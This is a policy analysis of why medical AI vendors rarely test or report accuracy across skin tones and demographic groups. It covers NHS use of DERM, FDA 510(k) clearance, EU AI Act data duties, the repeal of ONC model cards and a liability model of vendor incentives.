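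Any company whose product reads ordinary photographs could test it on DDI for almost nothing, if the license permits, without collecting new images. Kunwor and colleagues ran four models on DDI and three other public datasets using free cloud computing. But *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, an October 2026 review, reports that published accuracy figures by skin type remain rare, at least for dermoscope images. The cost of data can't explain why a company that already has the images doesn't report its results.

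Sharing data among hospitals lowers the cost of collecting diverse images only if those hospitals treat dark-skinned patients. ISIC is already a shared archive, but its range of skin tones is limited to that of the patients whose images went into it. A consortium of the 20 hypothetical clinics above could solve the melanoma problem in five years, but someone would have to choose the clinics for that purpose and pay them.

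Synthetic images cost even less, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, another October 2026 review, cites evidence that image generators can underrepresent dark skin or produce diagnostically unreliable images. This is unsurprising, because generators learn from the same archives, where dark skin is underrepresented. A generator can redraw a melanoma from light skin in a darker shade, but only real, biopsied cases can show whether melanoma on dark skin looks like that.

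A better starting model may save more money than any of these. Kunwor and colleagues gave DermLIP, an open model trained on a broad range of skin conditions, ten labeled images for each of the seven categories. Its balanced accuracy was 0.41, slightly above the 0.36 it reached with the full training set, while the cancer model scored 0.19 with the same images. A score of 0.41 is far too low for clinical use, but any vendor could afford 70 labeled images.

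### When the product collects the data

A company whose product is already in use has a much cheaper source of images than a university team. Skin Analytics, a London company, makes DERM, which reads dermoscope images of spots from patients with suspected skin cancer and can discharge patients whose spots are harmless without a dermatologist seeing them. In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, recommended DERM while the company gathers more evidence (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). In its draft guidance, NICE had judged DERM likely to be accurate in black or brown skin, but only about 3% of the data came from patients with black or brown skin.

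NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) therefore calls for accuracy figures across skin colors, ideally with skin tone measured by an instrument instead of judged by eye. Until those figures exist, NICE wants a dermatologist to review patients with skin types V and VI after DERM has assessed them, as the company's chief executive, Daly, explains in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*. This protects darker-skinned patients from being discharged without enough evidence that DERM is accurate for them, but they wait longer for an answer than other patients do.

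In *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics attributes the gap to the rarity of skin cancer in Black and Asian patients, saying they account for only 0.5% of UK cases. It also says there is no evidence that DERM does worse on black or brown skin. The company says it aims to comply with the evidence plan, although individual hospitals don't have to take part.

The number of patients is growing quickly. In October 2026 the NHS began introducing DERM at all 18 of its hospital trusts in South East England, which serve 9 million people (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). The company says DERM has already assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers. If 0.5% of those cancers were in Black and Asian patients, there would be about 125, enough to estimate a detection rate of around 95% to within about four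 percentage points. Few of them would be melanomas, so estimating the detection rate for melanoma would take longer.

Hospitals have to biopsy suspected cancers anyway, so Skin Analytics doesn't have to pay for the biopsies. It still needs to get skin tone recorded and find out what happened to the patients DERM discharged, since a missed cancer may not be found for months. Collecting this information will cost far less than recruiting the same patients from scratch.

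## US device clearance and the testing it does not ask for

DermaSensor was the first device of its kind, so its maker had nothing on the market to compare it with. Most medical AI goes through 510(k) clearance, an easier route that relies on such a comparison. If vendors mostly fix the problems regulators ask about, what the FDA asks in a 510(k) review matters a great deal, especially in radiology, which accounts for most authorized AI devices.

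### How 510(k) clearance works

Suppose a company has built software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves likely cases to the top of the radiologist's list. To get clearance, it goes through four steps:

1. The company picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market with the same intended use.
2. It shows that its software has the same technological features as the predicate, or that the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.
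3. It submits test results to support the comparison, often from running the software on stored scans with known diagnoses.
4. The FDA reviews the submission. If it agrees that the products are equivalent, it clears the software and posts a summary online.

The third step can require little of the company. The law requires the FDA to consider the least burdensome way for a company to show equivalence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Promoting Fairness in Medical Innovation*. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of 903 AI devices authorized up to August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them and stated that they had done none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the records don't show whether the company did one. The share is similar in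 orthopedics, where 22.8% of AI devices had no reported clinical testing, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*.

The predicate may be a weak basis for comparison. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traced the predicates of the AI devices authorized in 2024 and found that 50 of the 141 different predicates were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Comparing a trained model with conventional software can show that the two do the same job, but it reveals little about how the model performs on patients unlike those it learned from.

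Predicates also form chains, since each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. If every device in a chain were two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, the fifth successor would be ten points less sensitive than the original, even though each device was close to its predicate. Windecker and colleagues point out that a company can even use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

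A company with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, as DermaSensor did, but must then show that its device is safe and effective in its own right. In 2024 the median De Novo review took 372 days, compared with 151 for a 510(k). A company that can find a predicate therefore has a strong reason to use one.

### What buyers can find out

A hospital that wants to know how a cleared device performs on patients like its own will usually start with the public summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these, 53% gave no sample size, 95.5% gave no demographic details of the patients, and 91.3% contained no assessment of bias. A company may have run a test and left it out of the summary, and the FDA sees the full submission but the hospital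 does not.

Reporting has improved from a very low level. In an earlier count of 692 devices authorized up to 2023, only 3.6% of summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. Almarie and colleagues found that the summaries for 26 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (15.5%) did. Lin and colleagues found a similar rise in bias assessments, from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 onward. The FDA recommended better monitoring of bias in 2021, so the timing is consistent with vendors responding to regulators, but public concern about biased algorithms was also growing in those years.

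Journal articles mostly do not fill the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews 545 published validation studies of 252 radiology products. Of the studies, 392 described the patients' sex, age group or race, but only 77 gave both the number of patients in each group and the product's accuracy for that group. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Later studies were not clearly more likely to report subgroup results. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the data are consistent with anything from a 4% fall to a 13% rise.

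An overall figure leaves a lot of room for a weak subgroup. If S is a product's overall sensitivity and x is a group's share of the patients with the disease, the lowest sensitivity the product could have in that group is:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Walston and colleagues applied this to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies they found. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, if the product caught every case in men. Asian patients made up 14% of a typical data set that reported race, so the product could miss every case among them and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%. These are the worst results consistent with that average, and there is no evidence that Lunit's product comes close to them, but a buyer who has only the overall figure can't rule them out.

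Evidence that cleared devices improve patients' health is even scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorized up to December 5, 2025. Only three had trials whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or a return to the hospital. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

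That count makes the evidence look thinner than it is, because the search covered registered trials and did not look systematically for unregistered validation studies. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 272 of their 691 devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of medical devices without AI, which may lack outcome trials just as often. A trial that counts deaths would be excessive for software that measures the angle of a bone. Still, vendors seem to publish a fair amount about accuracy, very little about accuracy in particular groups, and almost nothing about whether patients do better.

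### Why a vendor might choose not to look

Testing subgroups properly takes far more patients than most vendors use. Walston and colleagues calculated how many people are needed to measure a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity separately in men and women, to within about five percentage points, if that sensitivity is near 90%. The test would need at least 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If 10% of those tested have the disease, the vendor would have to test about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. To reach 1,400 people from a group that makes up 14% of patients, a vendor that didn't specifically recruit from that group would have to test about 10,000 people. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 in the summaries that reported one.

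Suppose two companies have equally good software for finding collapsed lungs. The first tests it on 300 scans, reports a sensitivity of 90% and gets clearance. The second pays for 10,000 scans and finds that sensitivity is 92% in White patients and 80% in Black patients. Companies have to certify that they have left no material fact out of a 510(k), so the second company must report the gap. The FDA may then ask for more data or a warning on the label. If it asks for a warning, hospitals will see one on the second product only, although the first probably has the same fault.

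Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that start-ups also face this pressure from investors, because they raise money in short cycles and their valuations depend much more on getting clearance than on showing that patients benefit. Clearance is already expensive for a small company. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by a health care lawyer and an investment adviser, cites industry estimates above $500,000. Abulibdeh and colleagues also say that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not there is evidence of better outcomes. That argument is weaker, since Jain and colleagues found that very few cleared devices had drawn many insurance claims.

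Nobody has documented a vendor turning down a subgroup test for these reasons, and one of Walston and colleagues' results suggests that other causes also matter. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about as likely to report subgroup results as other studies (odds ratio 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.49 to 1.92). Academic researchers also mostly leave out subgroups, even though they have no clearance at stake. Small test sets and images stored without any record of race probably limit subgroup testing by both vendors and academics.

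The gap also exists outside the 510(k). In Japan, which has its own approval process, none of the approved radiology AI products came with accuracy figures by age, sex or ethnicity, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*.

The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, has been under review much longer than any AI device. By the 1990s, researchers had found that it was less accurate on dark skin. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the FDA's standard still called for testing a new model on only ten people, two of them "darkly pigmented". A vendor could meet that standard without measuring the loss of accuracy on dark skin. The Federation also reports that 34 years after the first findings, no manufacturer had built in a correction for skin tone.

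### Whether untested devices fail more often

If clearance lets weak products through, some of them should fail once hospitals start using them. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for specialty, clearance year and type of company. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly.

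The link between validation and recalls looks weaker in a newer analysis. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this difference disappeared when the team accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product that combines software and hardware, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (plausible range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges largely overlap.

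Built-in hardware made a bigger difference to recall rates. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. Many AI devices are scanners with an AI feature, and Lin and colleagues list recalls for a weak battery, a faulty lock and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A larger clinical test of the model would not have caught any of these faults.

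Recalls would also miss the faults that subgroup testing is meant to find. The FDA's adverse event database collects reports of individual incidents. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that slowly becomes less accurate produces nothing to report. The same is likely true of a model that has always missed more cases in one group. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that a product works equally well for everyone.

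### Why a cleared model tends to stay as it is

The FDA clears a particular version of a product. Models on the market are generally locked, so they don't learn from new patients, and a company that wants to make a significant change must seek clearance again. Suppose a vendor learns in January that its software misses collapsed lungs more often in women than in men, and has a retrained model ready in May. At the median review time, the FDA would clear it in October, and until then the company could sell only the old version.

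The special 510(k) is a faster review for certain changes to a company's own device. It accounted for 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024, so companies do change some products after clearance. Still, vendors seem to have brought few improved versions back to the FDA in earlier years. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified 69 devices cleared as of June 2022 that help detect or diagnose disease, and only eight had been resubmitted with improvements. Some of the others were too new to need an update.

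Change control plans were supposed to solve this problem. A company submits the plan with its device, and once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new submission. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* describes the plan's three parts: a list of the planned modifications, a modification protocol that sets out how the company will develop and test each one and what result counts as a pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the changes can include retraining the model, making it work with new scanners, or slightly adapting its intended use.

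The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan to update its model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to perform no worse than the old version in any subgroup. The subgroup condition prevents an update from harming one group to help another, but it doesn't require the company to close an existing gap.

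Almarie and colleagues found a plan for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. Plans were less common in radiology, where 15 of 125 devices had one (12%), than among the other devices, where 13 of 43 did (30%). They suggest that plans are rare because manufacturers are unsure how to put them into practice and because the rules were new. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and did not issue the final version until December 2024, after most of these companies had applied. The figures offer some support for unfamiliarity as a cause, because 24% of devices from US companies had a plan, compared with 11% of those from foreign companies.

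The FDA's guidance also doesn't specify which measurements should trigger an update or how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable, as Afdideh and colleagues note. The vendor has to decide both before launch, when it knows least about how its product will fail.

A further reason is that a plan permits updates but doesn't require them, so it is worth the effort for a vendor that already intends to improve its model. A vendor whose customers never ask about accuracy in women gains little from being allowed to improve it quickly.

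### What the FDA asks for now

Several recent FDA documents deal with subgroups, updates or monitoring, but they carry different weight.

| Document | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on change control plans | Final, December 2024; updated August 2025; not binding | How to specify, test and justify planned changes |
| Guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft, 2025 | Data management, validation, accuracy across subgroups, monitoring after sale |
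| Request for comment on real-world performance | Consultation, September to December 2025 | How to detect and respond to changes in accuracy |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | Consultation, August 2026 | Questions about risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterward |

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA comes closest to asking every AI vendor for the missing tests. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft has detailed recommendations on risk assessment, data management, validation and plans to detect when a model's data have drifted. *ClinGuard* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing clinical AI, says the draft also calls for evaluating bias across subgroups. But the FDA issued it as a draft, and even final guidance only describes what the agency recommends. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*,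 that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The finalized guidance on change control plans calls for a justified reference standard (the source of the correct answers used in testing) and for test data that the company keeps separate from development, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). Both make it harder for a vendor to pass off a worse model as an improvement.

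The other two are requests for ideas. CPI reports that respondents disagreed about how much monitoring the FDA should expect after sale. The FDA (2026) is also seeking feedback on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency can go further, and in March 2026 it made subgroup results a binding requirement for some skin-cancer devices. It has no equivalent rule for AI devices in general.

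### Fairness corrections that fail at the next hospital

A vendor may also have a good technical reason to leave out a published fairness correction. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such corrections still work at hospitals that didn't supply the training data.

Researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to recognize an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or a scan with nothing wrong. Models trained in the ordinary way made dangerous errors more often in some groups than in others. For enlarged hearts, the share of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The models also learned to detect patients' age, sex and race from the images. Those that encoded this information most strongly tended to have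 the largest gaps, which suggests they were using it as a shortcut, a pattern that helps predict the label in the training data but has no clinical basis.

The team tried several published corrections. One gives extra weight during training to the group on which the model does worst. Another, called DANN, adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. On new scans from the same hospital, these methods could close the gaps with little or no loss of AUROC, so a vendor who read only that result would conclude that the problem was solved.

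Then the researchers ran the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness didn't carry over as reliably. The team looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere, and in the other eight it was a reasonable guide.

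A change of hospital can affect one group more than another. A model trained on scans from Stanford wrongly labeled sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate when tested on Stanford scans. On scans from Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which a buyer there could not have predicted from the Stanford results.

Corrections can have drawbacks at the original hospital too. For scans with nothing wrong, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, meaning a predicted risk of 20%, for example, was closer to the truth for some groups than for others. A vendor has to decide which kind of equality matters more for its product, and people could reasonably disagree about the choice.

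These were research models trained on public data, and commercial products may behave differently. But the finding is consistent with other results in radiology AI. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% of their specificity in outside tests. Many published fairness corrections probably don't work outside the studies that proposed them, and so would fail the third test for a known mitigation.

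This is a good reason to be slow to ship a correction, but it also strengthens the case for testing. If fairness at one hospital doesn't predict fairness at the next, a single test before clearance can't establish it, and somebody has to keep measuring at each site. Yang and colleagues also found that picking the model that encoded the least demographic information gave fairer results at new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Of the methods they tried, DANN did best at new hospitals. A vendor could use both findings without collecting any new data.

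### Data duties in the EU

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires vendors to examine their data for biases likely to affect people's health and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid (2026), in *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias*, explain that the article applies to most medical AI. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the patients the product is for, and must take account of the places and settings where hospitals will use it. Under the EU's existing device rules, biased data matter only indirectly, because a device trained on them might not be safe or perform as claimed.

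A vendor that never checks subgroups could therefore break the law in Europe, whereas in the US its device might clear faster. How much the duty requires is less certain, because the Act doesn't define bias or say which groups a vendor has to compare, and it leaves the details to technical standards that are behind schedule. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing standards on data quality and bias and found none tailored to medical devices.

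Checking for racial bias also requires data on race, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act allows vendors to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, is not enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Niemiec and colleagues point out that the private bodies that certify devices in Europe may then be unable to check the vendor's work. The vendor would also have trouble running the same test on its next version.

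As of February 2026, these duties were due to apply to medical AI from August 2, 2027, but the European Commission had proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Products placed on the market before August 2, 2026 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. Vendors of these older products must still comply by August 2, 2030 if the products are intended for public authorities, including public hospitals.

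Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the vendor described the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed that description has to be. Afdideh and colleagues say that the EU has no real equivalent of the FDA's change control plan.

For older products sold to private hospitals, the exemption could discourage the repairs the Act is meant to bring about. A vendor keeps the exemption if it leaves a biased model alone, but may have to meet all the new requirements if it redesigns the model to correct the bias.

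## US rules on disclosure and on discriminatory algorithms

The United States has no general duty like Article 10, but it has tried to give buyers and users of medical AI a reason to care about known faults through two rules. One required record vendors to tell their customers how they built and tested their predictive models. The other made hospitals and doctors answerable for using discriminatory tools. Both cover software that the FDA never reviews, including many of the scores inside record systems. The disclosure requirement ends on December 28, 2026, less than two years after it took effect.

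### What record vendors had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for record systems. Vendors do not have to take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review, so a condition of certification affects nearly every hospital.

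ONC used this leverage in its HTI-1 rule, finalized in January 2024. The rule covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That definition includes even a plain regression such as Epic's first sepsis model. Vendors did not have to offer predictive tools, but from January 2025 those that did had to give users 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each one. This set of facts is commonly called a model card.

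According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, vendors had to state on the card who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, what data it was trained on, how they had validated it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that they had to list uses the tool was not meant for and state whether it used demographic data. Vendors had to write the card in plain language and make it available from within the software. They also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep that work up to date.

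HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor with a poor model could comply by describing it truthfully. ONC expected better-informed hospitals to choose better models, which it estimated could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. In effect, ONC assumed that demand for better models was weak because buyers couldn't tell good models from bad ones.

A card for Epic's first sepsis model might have shown that it relied on billing records, which a careful reader could have questioned. But vendors fill in their own cards, so the card would presumably have given Epic's own accuracy figure and not the much lower one that outside researchers found. Vendors also had to show the cards to their software's users but not to the public, so outsiders can't easily judge how complete the cards are.

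### Why ONC dropped the requirement

ONC proposed ending the requirement in December 2025, as part of a package called HTI-5, and finalized the package on October 26, 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC had proposed removing 34 criteria. It scaled that back but still ended the model cards and the risk management duties. The department expects the package as a whole to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

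In its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), ONC said vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the cards. ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also knew of no published evidence that the cards had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that the benefits it had forecast were not appearing.

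The evidence for this conclusion is thin. ONC's source for what clinicians do was an April 2025 letter from the record vendors' trade association, sent less than four months after the cards became mandatory. Vendors had an interest in ending the requirement, though they are better placed than the public to know how often anyone opens a card on their systems. Even the full year before the proposal was a short time to expect results, since Mass General Brigham's silent test of Epic's second sepsis model alone took six months.

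ONC was also looking mainly at the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the cards were most useful to a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. A committee might open a card twice, once before approving a tool and once when reviewing its performance. Those two views would barely change a count of clicks, but they could determine whether the tool scores thousands of patients.

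Still, the cards' defenders have no documented case of a hospital demanding a better model because of a card. The history of Epic's sepsis model also gives some reason to doubt that hospitals mainly lacked information. Version 1's poor results had been public since 2021, yet many organizations were still running it eight months after cards became mandatory. Another document about the current model does little to help a hospital that lacks the staff to switch.

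Vendors also complained that the rule was unfair because it applied to companies selling certified record systems but not to the many others selling similar tools. ONC agreed that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. Vendors have reason to object, but the gap matters less to hospitals, because most hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from their record vendor.

The change of administration mattered too. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited executive orders on racial equity and safe AI, both of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal cited a newer order directing agencies to review earlier AI rules and drop any that hindered American dominance in AI.

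A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. The California Attorney General (2026) defended them in a February letter, comparing them to nutrition labels. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement didn't mention the cards.

Hospitals can still use their contracts to ask for the same 31 facts, and to ask again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital system may get them, but a small one has less bargaining power and is less likely to be able to test the model itself.

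A powerful buyer such as Medicare can find out much more. In a pilot called WISeR, Medicare pays six AI vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. According to those records, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an unfinished website. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The AI may have passed doubtful cases to clinicians, so the difference does not necessarily reflect errors. Medicare kept these figures and, as the customer, could demand changes.

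### A duty on hospitals and doctors

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bans discrimination in health care on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. Section 92.210 of its regulations applies the ban to tools that support clinical decisions. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) explains that health care providers must not use such tools to discriminate and must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce disparities. These duties do not apply to the tools' developers. A provider does not break the rule every time a tool makes a mistake about a patient from a protected group.

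Providers have a reason to ask how a tool performs across subgroups, because a hospital that never asks may have failed to make reasonable efforts. Vendors may prefer to avoid the question, since a company that doesn't compare subgroups before seeking 510(k) clearance has no gap to report.

The repeal of the cards makes this duty harder to meet. One of ONC's arguments for HTI-5 was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. For a score the FDA doesn't review, that leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. A hospital trying to comply with that rule would want to know whose data the model was trained on and how the vendor tested it, but from December 28 vendors will no longer have to provide that information.

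ONC's argument implies that section 92.210 is still in force. It is unclear how often the department investigates or penalizes providers over an algorithm, and that frequency affects providers' behavior more than the rule's wording does. Suppose a discrimination case costs a hospital $500,000 in legal fees, settlement and repairs, and one case arises for every 50,000 wrong recommendations that its doctors follow. The expected cost is then $10 per wrong recommendation followed. If cases were ten times as common, it would be $100 under the same rule.

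### Why a company might neglect a small group

A provider's liability affects the vendor only if it changes which tools the provider buys or uses. Luan and colleagues modeled this effect mathematically. In their model, a company designs an AI tool that recommends one of two treatments. The company chooses how accurate to make the tool for each of two patient groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged, and earns a fee each time a physician uses it. The physician decides when to use the tool and is liable for some of its errors.

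Accuracy, ρ, is the probability that the tool recommends the right treatment, so an accuracy of 1/2 is no better than a coin toss. Reaching accuracy ρ for a group costs the company κ(ρ − 1/2)², so each additional point of accuracy costs more than the one before. The cost parameter κ is higher for the disadvantaged group because data on its members are scarcer.

A simplified illustration shows how this can leave a small group with a very poor tool. It is not the equilibrium in the paper, because it leaves out the physician. Suppose the company's revenue from a group rises in proportion to the group's size, n, and to the tool's accuracy above chance, at a rate p. Its profit from the group is then pn(ρ − 1/2) − κ(ρ − 1/2)², which is highest when:

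ρ − 1/2 = pn / 2κ

Suppose one group is a fifth the size of the other, and κ is three times as high for it. The company will give the smaller group 1/5 × 1/3, or one-fifteenth, of the accuracy above chance that it gives the larger group. If the tool is 90% accurate for the larger group, which is 40 points above chance, it will be about 2.7 points above chance for the smaller group, or roughly 53% accurate. The company earns more from each additional dollar it spends on the larger group, so this can happen even if everyone there is unprejudiced and knows about the problem.

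### What liability does to AI use

In Luan and colleagues' full model, the company must also consider whether the physician will use the tool. The physician starts with an estimate of which of two treatments is right. If both seem equally likely, a tool that is 80% accurate raises the chance of choosing correctly by 30 percentage points. If the physician is already 75% sure, it adds only 5 points, which may not be worth the cost to the patient. So the physician uses AI when unsure, and more often when the tool is more accurate.

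If the physician follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient, and the tool is less accurate for that group, the physician faces a liability cost. The share of a group's patients for whom the physician uses AI is:

share = (2ρ − 1) − 2k − 2(1 − ρ)L

Here k is the patient's cost of AI use minus the physician's private reward for using it, such as a payment from an insurer, and L is the liability cost. Both are fractions of the benefit of the right treatment, with the reward and the liability weighted by how much the physician cares about them. L is zero for advantaged patients, or when the tool is equally accurate for both groups.

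The table uses one set of numbers that satisfies the paper's conditions. The disadvantaged group is 80% as large as the advantaged one, its κ is 1.6 times as high, and k is 0.05. The company's fee is high enough to make 94% accuracy for the advantaged group worthwhile.

| Liability (L) | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | AI use, advantaged | AI use, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
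| None | 94% | 72% | 78% | 34% |
| 0.14 | 94% | 75% | 78% | 33% |
| Above 0.16 | 80% | 80% | 51% | 51% |

A small liability reduces AI use for the disadvantaged patients it is meant to protect. If the company left the tool unchanged, a liability of 0.14 would cut use in this group from 34% to 26%. But the company loses fees when physicians stop using its product, so it raises the tool's accuracy for this group to 75%, and use falls only to 33%.

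When the liability exceeds about 0.16, the company earns more by making the tool equally accurate for both groups, which removes the liability altogether. AI use in the disadvantaged group then rises to 51%, but the tool's accuracy for the advantaged group falls by 14 points.

According to the model's formulas, use initially falls only if, without liability, the tool would be less than 75% accurate for the disadvantaged group. Above that level, the company's improvements outweigh the physician's caution from the start.

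### How an equal-accuracy rule can harm both groups

A government could require equal accuracy instead of imposing liability, but Luan and colleagues found that this can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the same two groups face a lower fee, no liability and a tool that is a greater burden on patients. The burden of using AI, in money or distress, equals 20% of the benefit of the right treatment, while the physician's reward for using it carries a weight of 16%. Without the requirement, the company builds a tool that is 80% accurate for the advantaged group and 65% accurate for the disadvantaged one. If it must equalize accuracy, it builds one that is 71% accurate for both.

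The advantaged group loses because its tool has become much less accurate. The disadvantaged group also loses, even though its tool has improved from 65% to 71% accuracy. At 65%, the tool adds 15 points to the chance of the right treatment when the physician is completely unsure, and less in every other case. Its cost is equivalent to 20 points, so it isn't worth using on any of these patients, but the physician uses it on 22% of them because of the reward. At 71%, the tool is barely worth using in the most uncertain cases, but the physician now uses it on 34% of the group, and most of those patients are worse off as a result.

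Both groups would have been better off without the tool even before the mandate. With the mandate, the net loss compared with having no AI grows from the equivalent of 23 right treatments to 26 per 1,000 disadvantaged patients, and from 16 to 26 per 1,000 advantaged patients.

More generally, when there is no liability and the physician uses the tool at all, its average net benefit to a group's patients, as a fraction of the benefit of the right treatment, works out to:

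(ρ − 1/2 − patient's cost)² − (physician's reward)²

The first term shrinks as accuracy rises until the accuracy above chance equals the patient's cost, and then it grows. A mandate that raises a group's accuracy can therefore reduce the group's total benefit only if the tool was previously too inaccurate to be worth its cost to anyone in the group. This can happen, but under much narrower conditions than the claim that "equal accuracy harms the people it is meant to help" implies. Luan and colleagues note that the mandate can't make disadvantaged patients worse off if using AI brings the physician a private loss instead of a reward.

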